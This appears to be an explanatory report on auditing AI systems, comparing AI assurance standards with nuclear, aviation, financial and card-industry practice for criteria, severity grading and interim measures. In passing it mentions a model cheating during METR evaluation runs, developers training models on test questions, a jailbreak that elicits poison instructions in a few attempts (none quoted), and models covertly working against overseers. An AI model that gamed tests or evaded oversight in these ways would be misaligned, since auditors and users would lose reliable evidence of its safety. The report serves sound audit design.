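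ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, internal audits and a way of correcting faults. A certification body can audit a company against it, and a companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for those bodies. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process and follows it. The standard does not set an acceptable error rate, so a company can be certified while running a system it knows is unreliable.

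The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary and looser. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and helps an auditor decide what to ask, but NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. The Australian government's standard for AI in its own agencies is more concrete. The Digital Transformation Agency marks each criterion as required or recommended, and one required criterion is a plan for archiving and destroying data. An auditor can quickly check whether the plan exists, but not whether the AI system works well.

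European rules have more legal force. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their legal duties. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice, so the auditor and the developer still have to negotiate.

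Harmonised standards would come closest to PCI DSS. These are technical standards for the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The drafting has run late, and an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the meantime, an auditor can use a draft as guidance, but a company that follows a draft is not legally presumed to comply.

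The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluation instead of the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates version 1 to December 2025. Under AEF-1, anyone who owns shares in the evaluated company, or has a close relative who does, should step aside. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, separates their pay from their results and lets them choose their methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms on similar matters for evaluators who work inside a developer.

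SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it follows AEF-1 and also keeps some test tasks private. It doesn't let developers redact results for being unfavourable. Terms like these affect how much a reader can rely on a report. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluation could meet every condition in AEF-1 without establishing how safe a model has to be.

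The last option is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Suppose a bank claims that its assistant can't send a customer's money to a stranger. It might support this by claiming that the assistant has no access to the payment system and that a clerk checks every account number it suggests. Its evidence would be a list of the assistant's permissions and a log of the clerk's checks. The auditor tests each step of the argument. She might find that the list is a month old and may be out of date, or that the clerk approves 300 numbers an hour, which is probably too fast to check them properly.

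A safety case can be written for almost any system, and it shows the assumptions on which the system's safety depends. But the company writes it, and nothing in the document will show that the company forgot a hazard. The auditor has to draw up her own list of hazards and compare it with the company's. She also has to decide how much evidence is enough for each claim, so a safety case organises the criteria but does not replace them.

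### Levels of assurance

Even with good criteria, an audit's conclusion depends on how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor is in her conclusion. They don't grade the system's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What she takes on trust |
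|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | That her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her |
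| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models from the inside, and any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way around the checks |

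The auditor's methods change with her access. At AAL-1 she mostly runs her own tests for dangerous abilities and reads what the company gives her. At AAL-2 she also repeats some of the company's internal evaluations, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and confirms that the model she tested is the one in use. The last check guards against a common mistake, in which an auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal version runs with wider permissions.

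Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if large investments began soon. They call their cost figures very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in demand for them, although the paper openly describes what the lower levels miss.

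Giving auditors more access solves some measurement problems but not others. An auditor with logs of real conversations can check whether the system behaves the same way with customers as it does in her tests. But even with full access from OpenAI, METR would still have had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated.

### Conclusions with conditions attached

The proposal that an audit conclusion should lapse when its assumptions fail can work only if those assumptions are listed. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the certificate names the model version, the safety settings and how the model reaches its users, and it defines which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until the auditor has reviewed it. Kalkar and colleagues would add the permitted and excluded uses, the people affected, and who has the authority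 to decide. They point out that the same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and that a finding about the first use shouldn't carry over to the second.

Nobody has agreed on how much an AI system must change before its audit is no longer valid. Financial auditors have long used thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no equivalent for a rewritten prompt or a somewhat more capable model. Voiding the audit after every edit could invalidate its conclusion within a week, but voiding it only when the model is replaced would leave the certificate valid even after an administrator gave the assistant access to customers' accounts.

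Auditors can tie each condition to the reason the conclusion holds. The bank's assistant can't send money because it lacks access to the payment system. This conclusion still holds after a new model version, but not after a change in permissions. A conclusion about how often the assistant gives wrong answers should lapse when the model or prompt changes, and perhaps also when a different group of customers starts using the assistant.

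### Writing a provisional criterion

Auditors in other fields have had to work without settled rules, and nuclear regulators ruled on some reactor restarts before written criteria existed. An AI auditor without settled criteria can write one for a single audit, as long as she does so before seeing any results. Scientists call this pre-registration. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, has evaluators register their plan and then document and justify every departure from it, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

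The auditor begins with the harm, because it determines what she should count. She then chooses a metric and a threshold, and records how much effort she will put into drawing out the bad behaviour, since a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing that effort. Anthropic gives a similar caution about its own audits. Its researchers deliberately searched for interesting failures, so a difference in failure rates between two models may partly reflect how well the search suited each model. Finally, the auditor records the exact version of the system, an expiry date, and what evidence would lead her to change the threshold.

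Here is an invented example, for a pharmacy chain whose AI assistant answers customers' questions about medicines.

| Item | Entry, written before the test |
|---|---|
| Harm | A customer takes two medicines that are dangerous together because the assistant gave no warning |
| Metric | Share of test conversations about a dangerous pair in which the reply contains no clear warning. Two pharmacists grade each reply separately, and a third settles disagreements |
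| Threshold | At most 3 missed warnings in 400 conversations |
| Effort | Two testers spend 30 hours each looking for wordings that make the assistant miss a pair. The 400 conversations are a random draw from these wordings and from real customers' questions |
| System version | Model version, prompt of 2 November, drug database release 41, ordinary customer accounts |
| Expiry | 1 February, or as soon as the model, prompt or database changes |
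| What would change the threshold | A measured miss rate for the chain's own pharmacists, or a report of an injury. Any new threshold applies from the next test |

The limit of 3 misses makes it unlikely that an assistant with too high a miss rate will pass. Suppose the chain and the auditor agree that the assistant should miss fewer than 2 per cent of dangerous pairs. If the true rate were exactly 2 per cent, 400 conversations would produce 8 misses on average, and 3 or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower, provided that the 400 conversations are separate tests and not ten drug pairs asked forty times each. The limit is strict enough that an assistant with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would still fail about one test in seven.

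The 2 per cent figure is a judgement about how much risk customers should bear, not the result of a calculation. It remains provisional until somebody knows, for example, how often a human pharmacist misses the same pairs.

Suppose the assistant misses 4 warnings. The chain objects that one question was so garbled that no customer would have asked it. Without that question, the assistant would have passed, with 3 misses in 399. The objection may be fair, but the chain would not have raised it if the assistant had got the garbled question right. The auditor should report 4 misses in 400 and record that the criterion was not met. She can also report the result without the disputed question, to show how close it was, and write a rule about garbled questions for the next test.

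Pre-registration keeps people from moving the threshold, but it doesn't fix a bad metric. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the criteria that auditors can verify now from those that still lack a reliable method, and to have evaluators disclose when a method is missing. For some harms, such as a model covertly working against its overseers, auditors may have to record that no metric exists yet. An auditor can still check the permissions and monitoring around such a model, but shouldn't issue a pass on its behaviour.

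### Gaming the test or choosing the auditor

People who want fixed audit criteria and people who want flexible ones each worry about a real way to cheat. If everyone knows the test, a developer can train its model to pass it. Fixed tests also become outdated as models change, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative evaluation industry would reduce them to quick checklists. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own metrics and to widen the inquiry when they notice something odd.

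But if each auditor sets her own criteria, the company can look for one whose criteria it likes. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the risk of the underlying mortgages.

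Even with fixed criteria, a company can shop around for an auditor who applies them leniently, as some of the card industry's scanners did with the open database. The more direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate fund that would collect fees from AI companies and assign and pay the auditors. Flexible criteria would then be much less dangerous, though the fund would need protection from the companies that finance it.

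To limit gaming, auditors can keep the test questions private and change them regularly while making the harm, the scoring rule and the threshold public. Brundage and colleagues also propose that developers promise not to keep or train on an evaluation's questions without the auditor's consent. They suggest planting marked data in the questions so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

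Keeping test questions private makes their faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but a faulty private test might mislead auditors for years. A body other than the auditor and the developer would need to inspect the private questions. Until such a body exists, an auditor can at least have a second evaluator review a sample of her questions and publish how many were faulty.

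The table compares the patching rule from PCI DSS with a provisional criterion for AI behaviour.

| | Patching rule | Criterion for AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor observes | Installation dates in a log | Replies, which may vary with who seems to be asking |
| Would a second auditor agree? | Almost always, given the same logs | Only if both use the same scoring rule, question wording and effort |
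| Link to the harm | Short: attackers use known holes, and the patch closes them | An inference from test questions, some of which may be faulty |
| Who sets the threshold | The card brands' council | For now, usually the developer, the auditor, or the two in a contract |
| How long a result lasts | Until the next assessment, if the company keeps patching | Until the expiry date or the first change that affects it |
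| Easiest way to cheat | Grade a critical flaw as merely high | Train on the test, argue about the scoring, or pick a lenient auditor |
| What a pass supports | The company patched the sampled machines on time | This version stayed within the limit, under these conditions and with this much effort to make it fail |

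## Writing a finding and grading its severity

Once an auditor has a criterion, even a provisional one, she can compare the system with it and write down the gap. Other people will use her finding to decide whether to stop the system, what to repair and how soon. If she leaves out how often the fault occurs or what harm it can do, they will have to guess, and the people responsible for the fault will probably underestimate both.

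### The four elements of a finding

In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, writes the rules for government auditors. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), covers performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. For these audits, GAO's *Requirements* divides a finding into four elements: criterion, condition, cause and effect. The criterion is the required or expected state, and the condition is the state the auditor found. The cause explains the difference between them, and the effect is the actual or potential result of that difference.

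Not every finding needs all four elements. An auditor asked only to report a programme's status can just describe the condition. If she wants the fault corrected, she also needs to give the cause, which shows what to change, and the effect, which shows why it is worth changing.

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to settle 20,000 household claims a month. The agent reads each claim, works out what the insurer owes and instructs the payment system to pay. Before each payment, it must check that the customer's policy was in force and covers the loss. An auditor draws a random sample of 600 claims from one month and finds 9 that the agent paid without this check. In a hurry, she might write that "the agent does not always follow claims procedures, which may expose the company to risk". The insurer couldn't dispute this sentence, but it is too vague to act on. A usable version has all four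 elements.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Before paying a claim, the agent must look up the policy and confirm that it was in force and covers the loss |
| Condition | In a random sample of 600 claims from a month's 20,000, the agent paid 9 (1.5 per cent) without looking up the policy. The policy database has no record of a query for any of the nine |
| Cause | The payment system releases money on the agent's instruction, whether or not a check has taken place. Nobody yet knows why the agent skips the check |
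| Effect | About 300 payments a month go out unchecked (95 per cent interval: roughly 140 to 570). The auditor did the nine missing checks herself and found that two of the policies had lapsed |

The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from about 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, or about 140 to 570 payments in 20,000 claims. The auditor can extend her result to the whole month because she drew the sample at random. The number of payments the insurer didn't owe is much less certain. Two such payments in the sample of 600 would mean about 67 a month, but the interval runs from about 8 to 240.

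The auditor based the condition on the database's query log. The agent also writes a note on each claim, but a note that it checked the policy is only the agent's own account. GAO considers evidence from an auditor's direct examination generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

The cause is often the hardest element of a finding to establish for an AI system. Writing that "the model hallucinated" only renames the condition. The missing control around the model is usually easier to find, and GAO points out that a weakness in controls may be the cause of a finding. Here, the payment system should have refused to pay without proof of a check. The auditor can state this with confidence without explaining the agent's behaviour.

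### Grades in certification and financial audits

A grade is useful only if it triggers a response. Bodies that certify companies against ISO management standards, such as the one for AI, follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which has two grades. The rules for auditors of American listed companies have three grades for weaknesses in financial controls.

| Scheme | Grade | Test | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
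| ISO certification | Minor nonconformity | The company misses a requirement, but its management system can still achieve its intended results | The company can be certified once the certifier accepts its plan for a correction and corrective action |
| ISO certification | Major nonconformity | The gap affects the system's ability to achieve those results | No certificate until the certifier has verified the correction and corrective action |
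| Financial audit | Deficiency | A control would not prevent or detect an accounting error in time | The auditor informs management in writing |
| Financial audit | Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | The auditor informs the board's audit committee in writing |
| Financial audit | Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would go unnoticed | The auditor gives an adverse opinion on the company's financial controls, which investors can read |

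Both schemes rely on judgement. GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* bases the two higher financial grades on the magnitude of the impact, its likelihood and the nature of the deficiency, but sets no numerical thresholds. An ISO auditor could grade the claims agent's fault as minor because 591 of the 600 claims showed no such fault, or as major because the insurer had no way of noticing the other nine. A financial auditor might record only a deficiency, since 67 wrong payments a month would hardly distort a large insurer's accounts. That low grade reflects the risk to the accounts, so it doesn't show that the agent is safe to leave running.

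### The NRC's colours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, grades many of its findings by calculation. Its *Significance Determination Process* (2026) bases the grade on how much a fault raised the yearly frequency of core damage (the overheating and break-up of a reactor's fuel) above the plant's normal level. An increase of up to 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, is Green, up to 10⁻⁵ is White, up to 10⁻⁴ is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. The limits are ten times lower for faults that could lead to a large early release of radioactive material.

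Suppose a broken pump adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the frequency of core damage and can't work for 90 days. The increase for the year is 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 90/365, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the finding is White. It would have been Green if the fault had lasted 18 days, and Yellow after about six months. Repair time counts toward the duration for as long as the pump can't do its job.

An NRC finding is the operator's deficient performance, such as a missing maintenance procedure, rather than the broken pump that resulted. The NRC grades the finding by the risk from the equipment failure it caused. Other NRC processes handle failures that deficient performance didn't cause. An AI auditor should exclude such cases only if another process handles them, because a model can behave dangerously even when nobody has broken a rule.

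The grade also doesn't depend on whether anyone was hurt. In a letter to one operator, NRC acknowledged that a loss of cooling at a shut-down reactor had "no actual safety consequence", because the staff restored cooling well before the water boiled. It still gave the finding a preliminary grade above Green. No automatic system was available to inject water, and the main containment wasn't functional. By the same reasoning, the insurer shouldn't get a lower grade if all nine customers turn out to have had valid policies.

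An inspector usually makes the first assessment, and a panel decides the preliminary colour of any finding that may be above Green. The operator can then respond at a public conference or in writing, and can appeal against the final grade. If information is missing after a reasonable time, the panel decides using what it has. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the finding. A leading AI developer might release two major models in that time, so an AI auditor would need a much faster procedure.

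### How a colour becomes a response

NRC combines the colours of a plant's findings with its performance indicators, which are safety statistics the operator reports every quarter. The colour method goes back to a 1999 Commission paper, and its thresholds match those of the indicators so that the two can be combined (NRC, 2006). NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) assigns each plant to a column of the Action Matrix, a table that sets out the expected response.

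| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | Normal inspections; the operator corrects its own faults |
| 2 | Any other White | The operator analyses the cause, and NRC carries out an extra inspection to review the analysis |
| 3 | One Yellow | The operator also examines whether its safety culture contributed, and NRC makes its own assessment of the extent of condition |
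| 4 | Several Yellows, or one Red | An outside assessment of safety culture, a meeting with the Commission, a broad inspection, and written commitments the operator must meet before leaving the column |
| 5 | NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | An order to shut down |

NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) revised the criteria for columns 2, 3 and 4 in May 2026, so older descriptions of them are out of date. It also means that White findings no longer move a plant out of column 1 if the operator identifies them, which gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. The operator still has to analyse the cause, and NRC reviews the analysis.

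The matrix leaves little to negotiate once the colours are final. NRC staff who want to depart from the listed range of actions need approval from the agency's Executive Director for Operations, who must inform the Commission. A finding still counts while the operator appeals against it. An operator can't avoid column 4 by closing one Yellow finding before NRC finishes grading another. For example, if the first was open on 1 January and the inspection that found the second ended in March, both count from 1 January. NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) applies to plants in column 5, and sometimes to those in column 4, and adds a restart checklist.

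### Why most AI findings have no such number

The NRC can quantify the severity of a broken pump because it has risk models of nuclear plants. These models combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies with the sequences of failures that end in core damage. An analyst can assume the pump has failed and calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. No accepted model links a failed AI test to a probability of harm in this way.

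Suppose an auditor finds that a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison in 3 of 100 attempts. To turn this into a probability of harm, she would need to know how many people will try it, how many of them could use the answer, and how many would have found the recipe elsewhere. If each of these three estimates has a tenfold range, the result could vary by a factor of a thousand. White and Yellow each cover a factor of ten, so the same finding could be Green or Red. Unlike a pump's failure rate, the number of attempts may also jump overnight if somebody posts the jailbreak online.

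The claims agent is an easier case because the auditor can count the missed checks and the insurer can price them. But her 1.5 per cent comes from a month when customers presumably didn't know about the fault. If fraudsters discovered what makes the agent skip the check, the rate could rise quickly, and she has no model of how likely that is.

Some NRC findings are also hard to estimate with the available quantitative tools. *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (NRC, 2019) offers an alternative for these findings. Staff begin by ruling out any colours (severity grades) that cannot reasonably apply. They make fairly cautious assumptions, for example that operators do little or nothing to recover from the fault. An AI auditor can begin in the same way, because it is often easier to agree on which grades are impossible than on which one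 is right.

### A substitute grid

Without a risk model, an auditor can grade an AI finding by asking how bad one failure could be, how many cases it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether anyone would notice. The cut-offs in the grid below are invented for illustration, and each organisation would have to set its own before an audit.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of one failure, at its credible worst | Annoyance, or a loss the victim hardly feels | A substantial loss of money, a wrongly refused service, or an injury that heals | Death, permanent injury, or harm to many people at once |
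| Reach, at the upper end of the estimate | Fewer than 10 cases a month | 10 to 1,000 | More than 1,000, or impossible to estimate |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo it fully within days | Someone can undo part of it, or all of it with great effort | Nobody can undo it |
| Detectability | Someone would normally notice before the harm occurs | Someone would normally notice within a month | The harm could continue for months unnoticed |

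A finding starts as minor if its consequence is low, moderate if it is medium and serious if it is high. It moves up one grade if any of the other three rows is high, so a finding with a high consequence can become critical. No row can lower the grade. The insurer could repair a minor fault at the next routine update and a moderate one within 90 days. For a serious fault, it would need an interim measure within two working days, and someone outside the claims department would decide whether the agent keeps running. For a critical fault, the insurer would stop the agent the same day.

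Starting from the consequence avoids grading a fault that can kill below a nuisance, which can happen when auditors score each row and multiply. Engineers have long done this in failure mode and effects analysis, where they rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. A rare, easily noticed fault that can kill then scores 40 (10 × 2 × 2), while a common, hidden nuisance scores 75 (3 × 5 × 5).

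For the claims agent, the auditor can rule out "critical", since a wrongly paid household claim would not cause a death. She rates the consequence as medium, because a payment may run to thousands of dollars and a customer who has spent the money may have to return it. The reach is medium, at up to 570 payments a month. Reversibility is medium, because the insurer can reclaim some of the money but probably not all. She rates detectability as high, since an unchecked payment looks like any other and only her sample exposed the problem. The consequence rating makes the finding moderate, and the detectability rating raises it to serious.

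### When graders disagree

The insurer's claims manager could use the same grid and reach a different grade. He might say the consequence is low because the insurer bears the loss and is barely affected by it. He might add that the finance team compares payments with policies every month and would catch any made on lapsed policies. He would then grade the finding as minor, two steps below the auditor's grade, although they agree on every figure. The first claim depends on whose loss counts, which more sampling can't settle. The auditor can test the second by asking whether the finance team caught the two payments on lapsed policies in her sample.

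Graders are likely to disagree even when none of them has an interest in the result. If two graders agree on each row four times out of five, independently of the other rows, they will agree on all four only about 41 per cent of the time. They may still arrive at the same grade, but an auditor shouldn't rely on this. NRC has had similar trouble with a simpler question, whether a deficiency is large enough to count as a finding. In 2026 it moved the criteria for this into the more structured grading process to reduce subjectivity. Staff who disagree with a result must take it to a review board, and a director then approves the outcome.

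An AI auditor can have two people grade each finding separately, using a few graded examples from past cases, and write down their reasons before they compare results. If they can't agree, the higher grade stands until someone with no stake in the product decides. This will sometimes cause unnecessary delays, but using the lower grade could leave a dangerous system running in the meantime.

A disagreement may also start with the criterion, when it is unclear whether a rule applies. The NRC lets inspectors drop such an issue if settling it would take a lot of work and it would be Green at most. AI auditors will meet many unclear criteria, and the same policy would save their effort for those that could matter. It would require them to estimate severity roughly before the finding is certain.

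The grid has weaknesses that remain even when graders agree. An increase from 1,000 to 1,001 cases can raise the grade, although nothing important has changed. One high row has the same effect on the grade as three. If two companies set different cut-offs, their "serious" findings can't be compared.

### Negotiating the wording

The auditee usually sees a draft of the finding, and should, because auditors make mistakes. If the insurer finds a record showing that the agent did check one of the nine policies, the auditor has to change the condition to 8 in 600. The rate falls to 1.3 per cent, and the grade stays the same.

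A request to write that "evidence of the policy check was not retained in a small number of cases" is different, because readers would assume the agent made the checks and lost the records. The insurer might instead ask her to report two wrong payments in 600 and leave out the nine missed checks. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only the wrong payments would hide seven cases in which the control failed and the customer happened to be covered.

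Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. They also note that public information about AI assessments rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The NRC's public conferences make such influence easier to see. An auditor working under a private contract can keep her first draft and list every later change, along with who asked for it and what evidence they gave. She can then correct a wrong count without agreeing to soften the wording.

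### Splitting one finding into several

The insurer could also propose three smaller findings. One would record that nine claims lack a policy check, another that the payment system doesn't require proof of a check, and the last that the monthly quality report doesn't count skipped checks. Each seems minor by itself. The first looks like an occasional lapse, the second like a possible improvement and the third like a gap in a report. Together they mean that the insurer pays some claims without a policy check and nobody would notice.

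GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* has auditors evaluate control weaknesses individually and together, and consider how they are connected. In a financial audit, several deficiencies can combine into a material weakness. An ISO certifier can likewise treat several minor nonconformities against the same requirement as a major one.

NRC's matrix is less strict here, because column 3 requires a Yellow and even a long list of Greens leaves a plant in column 1. NRC tracks patterns separately, recording a theme if at least 20 findings in a year involve human performance, whatever their colours. Once the theme has appeared in three consecutive assessment letters, it becomes an issue with its own follow-up and conditions for closing it. An AI auditor with fewer findings could ask whether one change would have prevented several of them. If so, they probably belong in one finding, graded for their combined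 effect.

### Grading by ease of repair

Severity describes the harm a fault can do while it exists, so a fault isn't minor just because an engineer can fix it in an afternoon. Requiring proof of a check before each payment might take only a few lines of code, but the agent may have been paying unchecked claims for months. In the NRC example, a pump that was out of action for 90 days still gets a White finding even if the repair took an hour. If a fault is quick to repair, that is a good reason to repair it today, and the auditor can record the expected repair time separately from the grade.

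Developers may also grade a fault too low when nobody knows how to fix it. For example, a developer that can't stop new jailbreaks may list them as a known limitation with a low grade, because a high grade would require a repair it can't make. In the NRC's calculation, a fault adds more risk the longer it lasts. A model that stays vulnerable for a year should therefore get at least as high a grade as one that its developer repairs in a week, and the lack of a repair makes an interim measure more urgent.

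## Interim measures while the defect remains

When an auditor reports a serious finding, the repair may be weeks away, and for some AI faults nobody yet knows what the repair will be. Until the fault is repaired, the operator can keep running the system unchanged, run it with limits, or stop it. Running it unchanged is reasonable for a minor fault that can wait for the next update. For anything worse, the operator needs to know how much risk a temporary safeguard would leave and whether stopping would hurt anyone. These questions are hard to answer fairly with a deadline approaching, so nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and the payment card industry have settled many of the answers in advance.

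### Seventy-two hours for a diesel generator

An American reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If some of it fails, federal regulation requires the operator to shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications permit (eCFR, *Technical specifications*).

The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors require two connections to the electricity grid and two diesel generators, which power the safety equipment if the grid fails. When one diesel breaks down, the plant has 72 hours to restore it. If a grid connection is also out, the plant has 12 hours to restore either the connection or the diesel. If both diesels are out, it has 2 hours to restore one. A plant that misses its deadline must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours and reach a cooler shutdown state within 12.

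Besides working on the repair during the 72 hours, the staff check that grid power is available, first within an hour and then every eight hours. Within about a day they must also establish that the second diesel doesn't share the first one's fault, or start it to show that it runs. This quick check on the extent of condition matters because the plant now depends on the second diesel.

An old NRC notice explains that a plant should be able to cope with the failure of any single safety component, which is why it has two of each. With one diesel generator out of service it no longer can, and the allowed time is a temporary exception to that requirement. The limit also keeps the accumulated risk small. The broken pump in the earlier example added 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ over 90 days, but would have added only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ over three days.

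The time allowed can vary if somebody has justified the variation. Plants with an approved programme may calculate some of their limits from their own risk models. One plant's specifications, published by NRC, allow a diesel to be out of service for 7 days. A temporary note extends this to 14 days while workers clean and coat a fuel storage tank, but only if the drained tank is the sole reason the diesel is out of service, and only while the smaller tank beside the engine stays above its low-level alarm.

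### Flying with something broken

An airline's minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. Each item has a repair category. The airline must repair category B items within 3 days, C items within 10 and D items within 120. For category A, the list gives a separate limit for each item. A safety-related item that isn't on the list must work before the aircraft can leave.

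Most items also come with conditions, called provisos. FAA's *AC 120-125* (2023), a guide to these lists, advises airlines to make them specific. Suppose one of an airliner's two air-conditioning units fails, and the list allows ten days of flying provided the aircraft stays below 25,000 feet. A mechanic follows a maintenance procedure to secure the broken unit, and the pilots follow an operating procedure to plan a lower flight. Someone records the deferral and puts a placard by the switch, steps that FAA's *AC 91-67A* also covers. After ten days the aircraft stays on the ground until the unit works, unless FAA has authorised an extension.

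A mechanic who finds a fault doesn't have to judge whether the aircraft can fly with only one working unit, because engineers and regulators decided that when they wrote the minimum equipment list. The list works for faults that somebody foresaw, but it helps less with a fault in the design itself, for which the authority has to invent a measure quickly, as the FAA did in its 2018 directive to pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX.

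### A form for the rule a company cannot follow

The card industry can't foresee each company's difficulties, so it has each company justify its own safeguard on a form called the compensating control worksheet. Because the company designs the safeguard, the standard sets conditions for it. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, the safeguard must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence.

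The entries below are for an invented retailer whose older tills no longer receive patches. The fields come from WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*.

| Field | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The maker of the older tills has stopped releasing patches, and replacements will arrive in seven months |
| Compensating control | The tills are on a separate network that accepts connections only from the payment processor |
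| Objective | No attacker can compromise a till through a known vulnerability |
| Remaining risk | An attacker who takes over the processor's connection could still reach an unpatched till |
| Validation | A tester tried to reach the tills from the shop's office network and from the internet, and failed |
| Maintenance | The network manager reviews the connection rules every week and after every change |

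A retailer without a genuine constraint would have to use the customized approach instead of a compensating control. Even with such a constraint, it needs complete paperwork. The PCI Security Standards Council warns in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* that an assessor may be unable to validate the control without it.

The form's field for remaining risk is the most useful one to copy. A company that has just built a safeguard would rather describe what the safeguard stops, but a box marked "remaining risk" is awkward to leave empty. The form has no field for an end date, so if the control passes every yearly review, the retailer could still be running the old tills in ten years.

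### Purpose, owner, test, expiry and default

All three designs specify the temporary measure's purpose, make somebody responsible for it and require a test to show that it works. The reactor and aircraft rules also set an expiry date and specify what happens if the repair is late.

| | Reactor specifications | Aircraft equipment list | Card worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enough backup power available during the repair | Keep the aircraft safe to fly without the item | Meet the objective of a rule the company can't follow |
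| Owner | The plant operator | The airline, with separate tasks for mechanics and pilots | The company |
| Test | Check the grid connections and the other diesel | Carry out the listed procedures | The company tests the control, and the assessor examines it |
| Expiry | 2 to 72 hours in the cases above | 3, 10 or 120 days for categories B, C and D | None, but a review every year |
| Default | Shut down | Stay on the ground | The assessor marks the requirement "not in place" |

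The default is probably the most important row. Without one, a system whose repair is overdue keeps running until somebody takes the trouble to stop it and accepts the blame for doing so. If the default is shutdown, the person who wants to continue has to ask for more time and give a reason. The production manager in the plant example could let a doubtful valve run for months without making a decision she would have to defend, but she couldn't do that if the permission to run lapsed on the 21st.

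Fixed deadlines can push people into a hasty repair, and a regulator may still extend them when a shutdown would be expensive, as the NRC did for the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001. Stopping a deployment can also do harm. If a pharmacy chain switches off an assistant that warns customers about dangerous combinations of medicines, some customers will get no warning. The default should therefore be the safest state the operator can reach, which may mean sending questions to a pharmacist instead of just closing the service.

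### Five years of fire watches

Fire protection at American reactors shows what can happen when an interim measure has no expiry date. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to protect at least one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown. A plant can do this with a barrier that withstands fire for one or three hours. If the barrier is faulty, the plant can post a fire watch while it makes repairs, with staff staying in the area or patrolling it, often once an hour.

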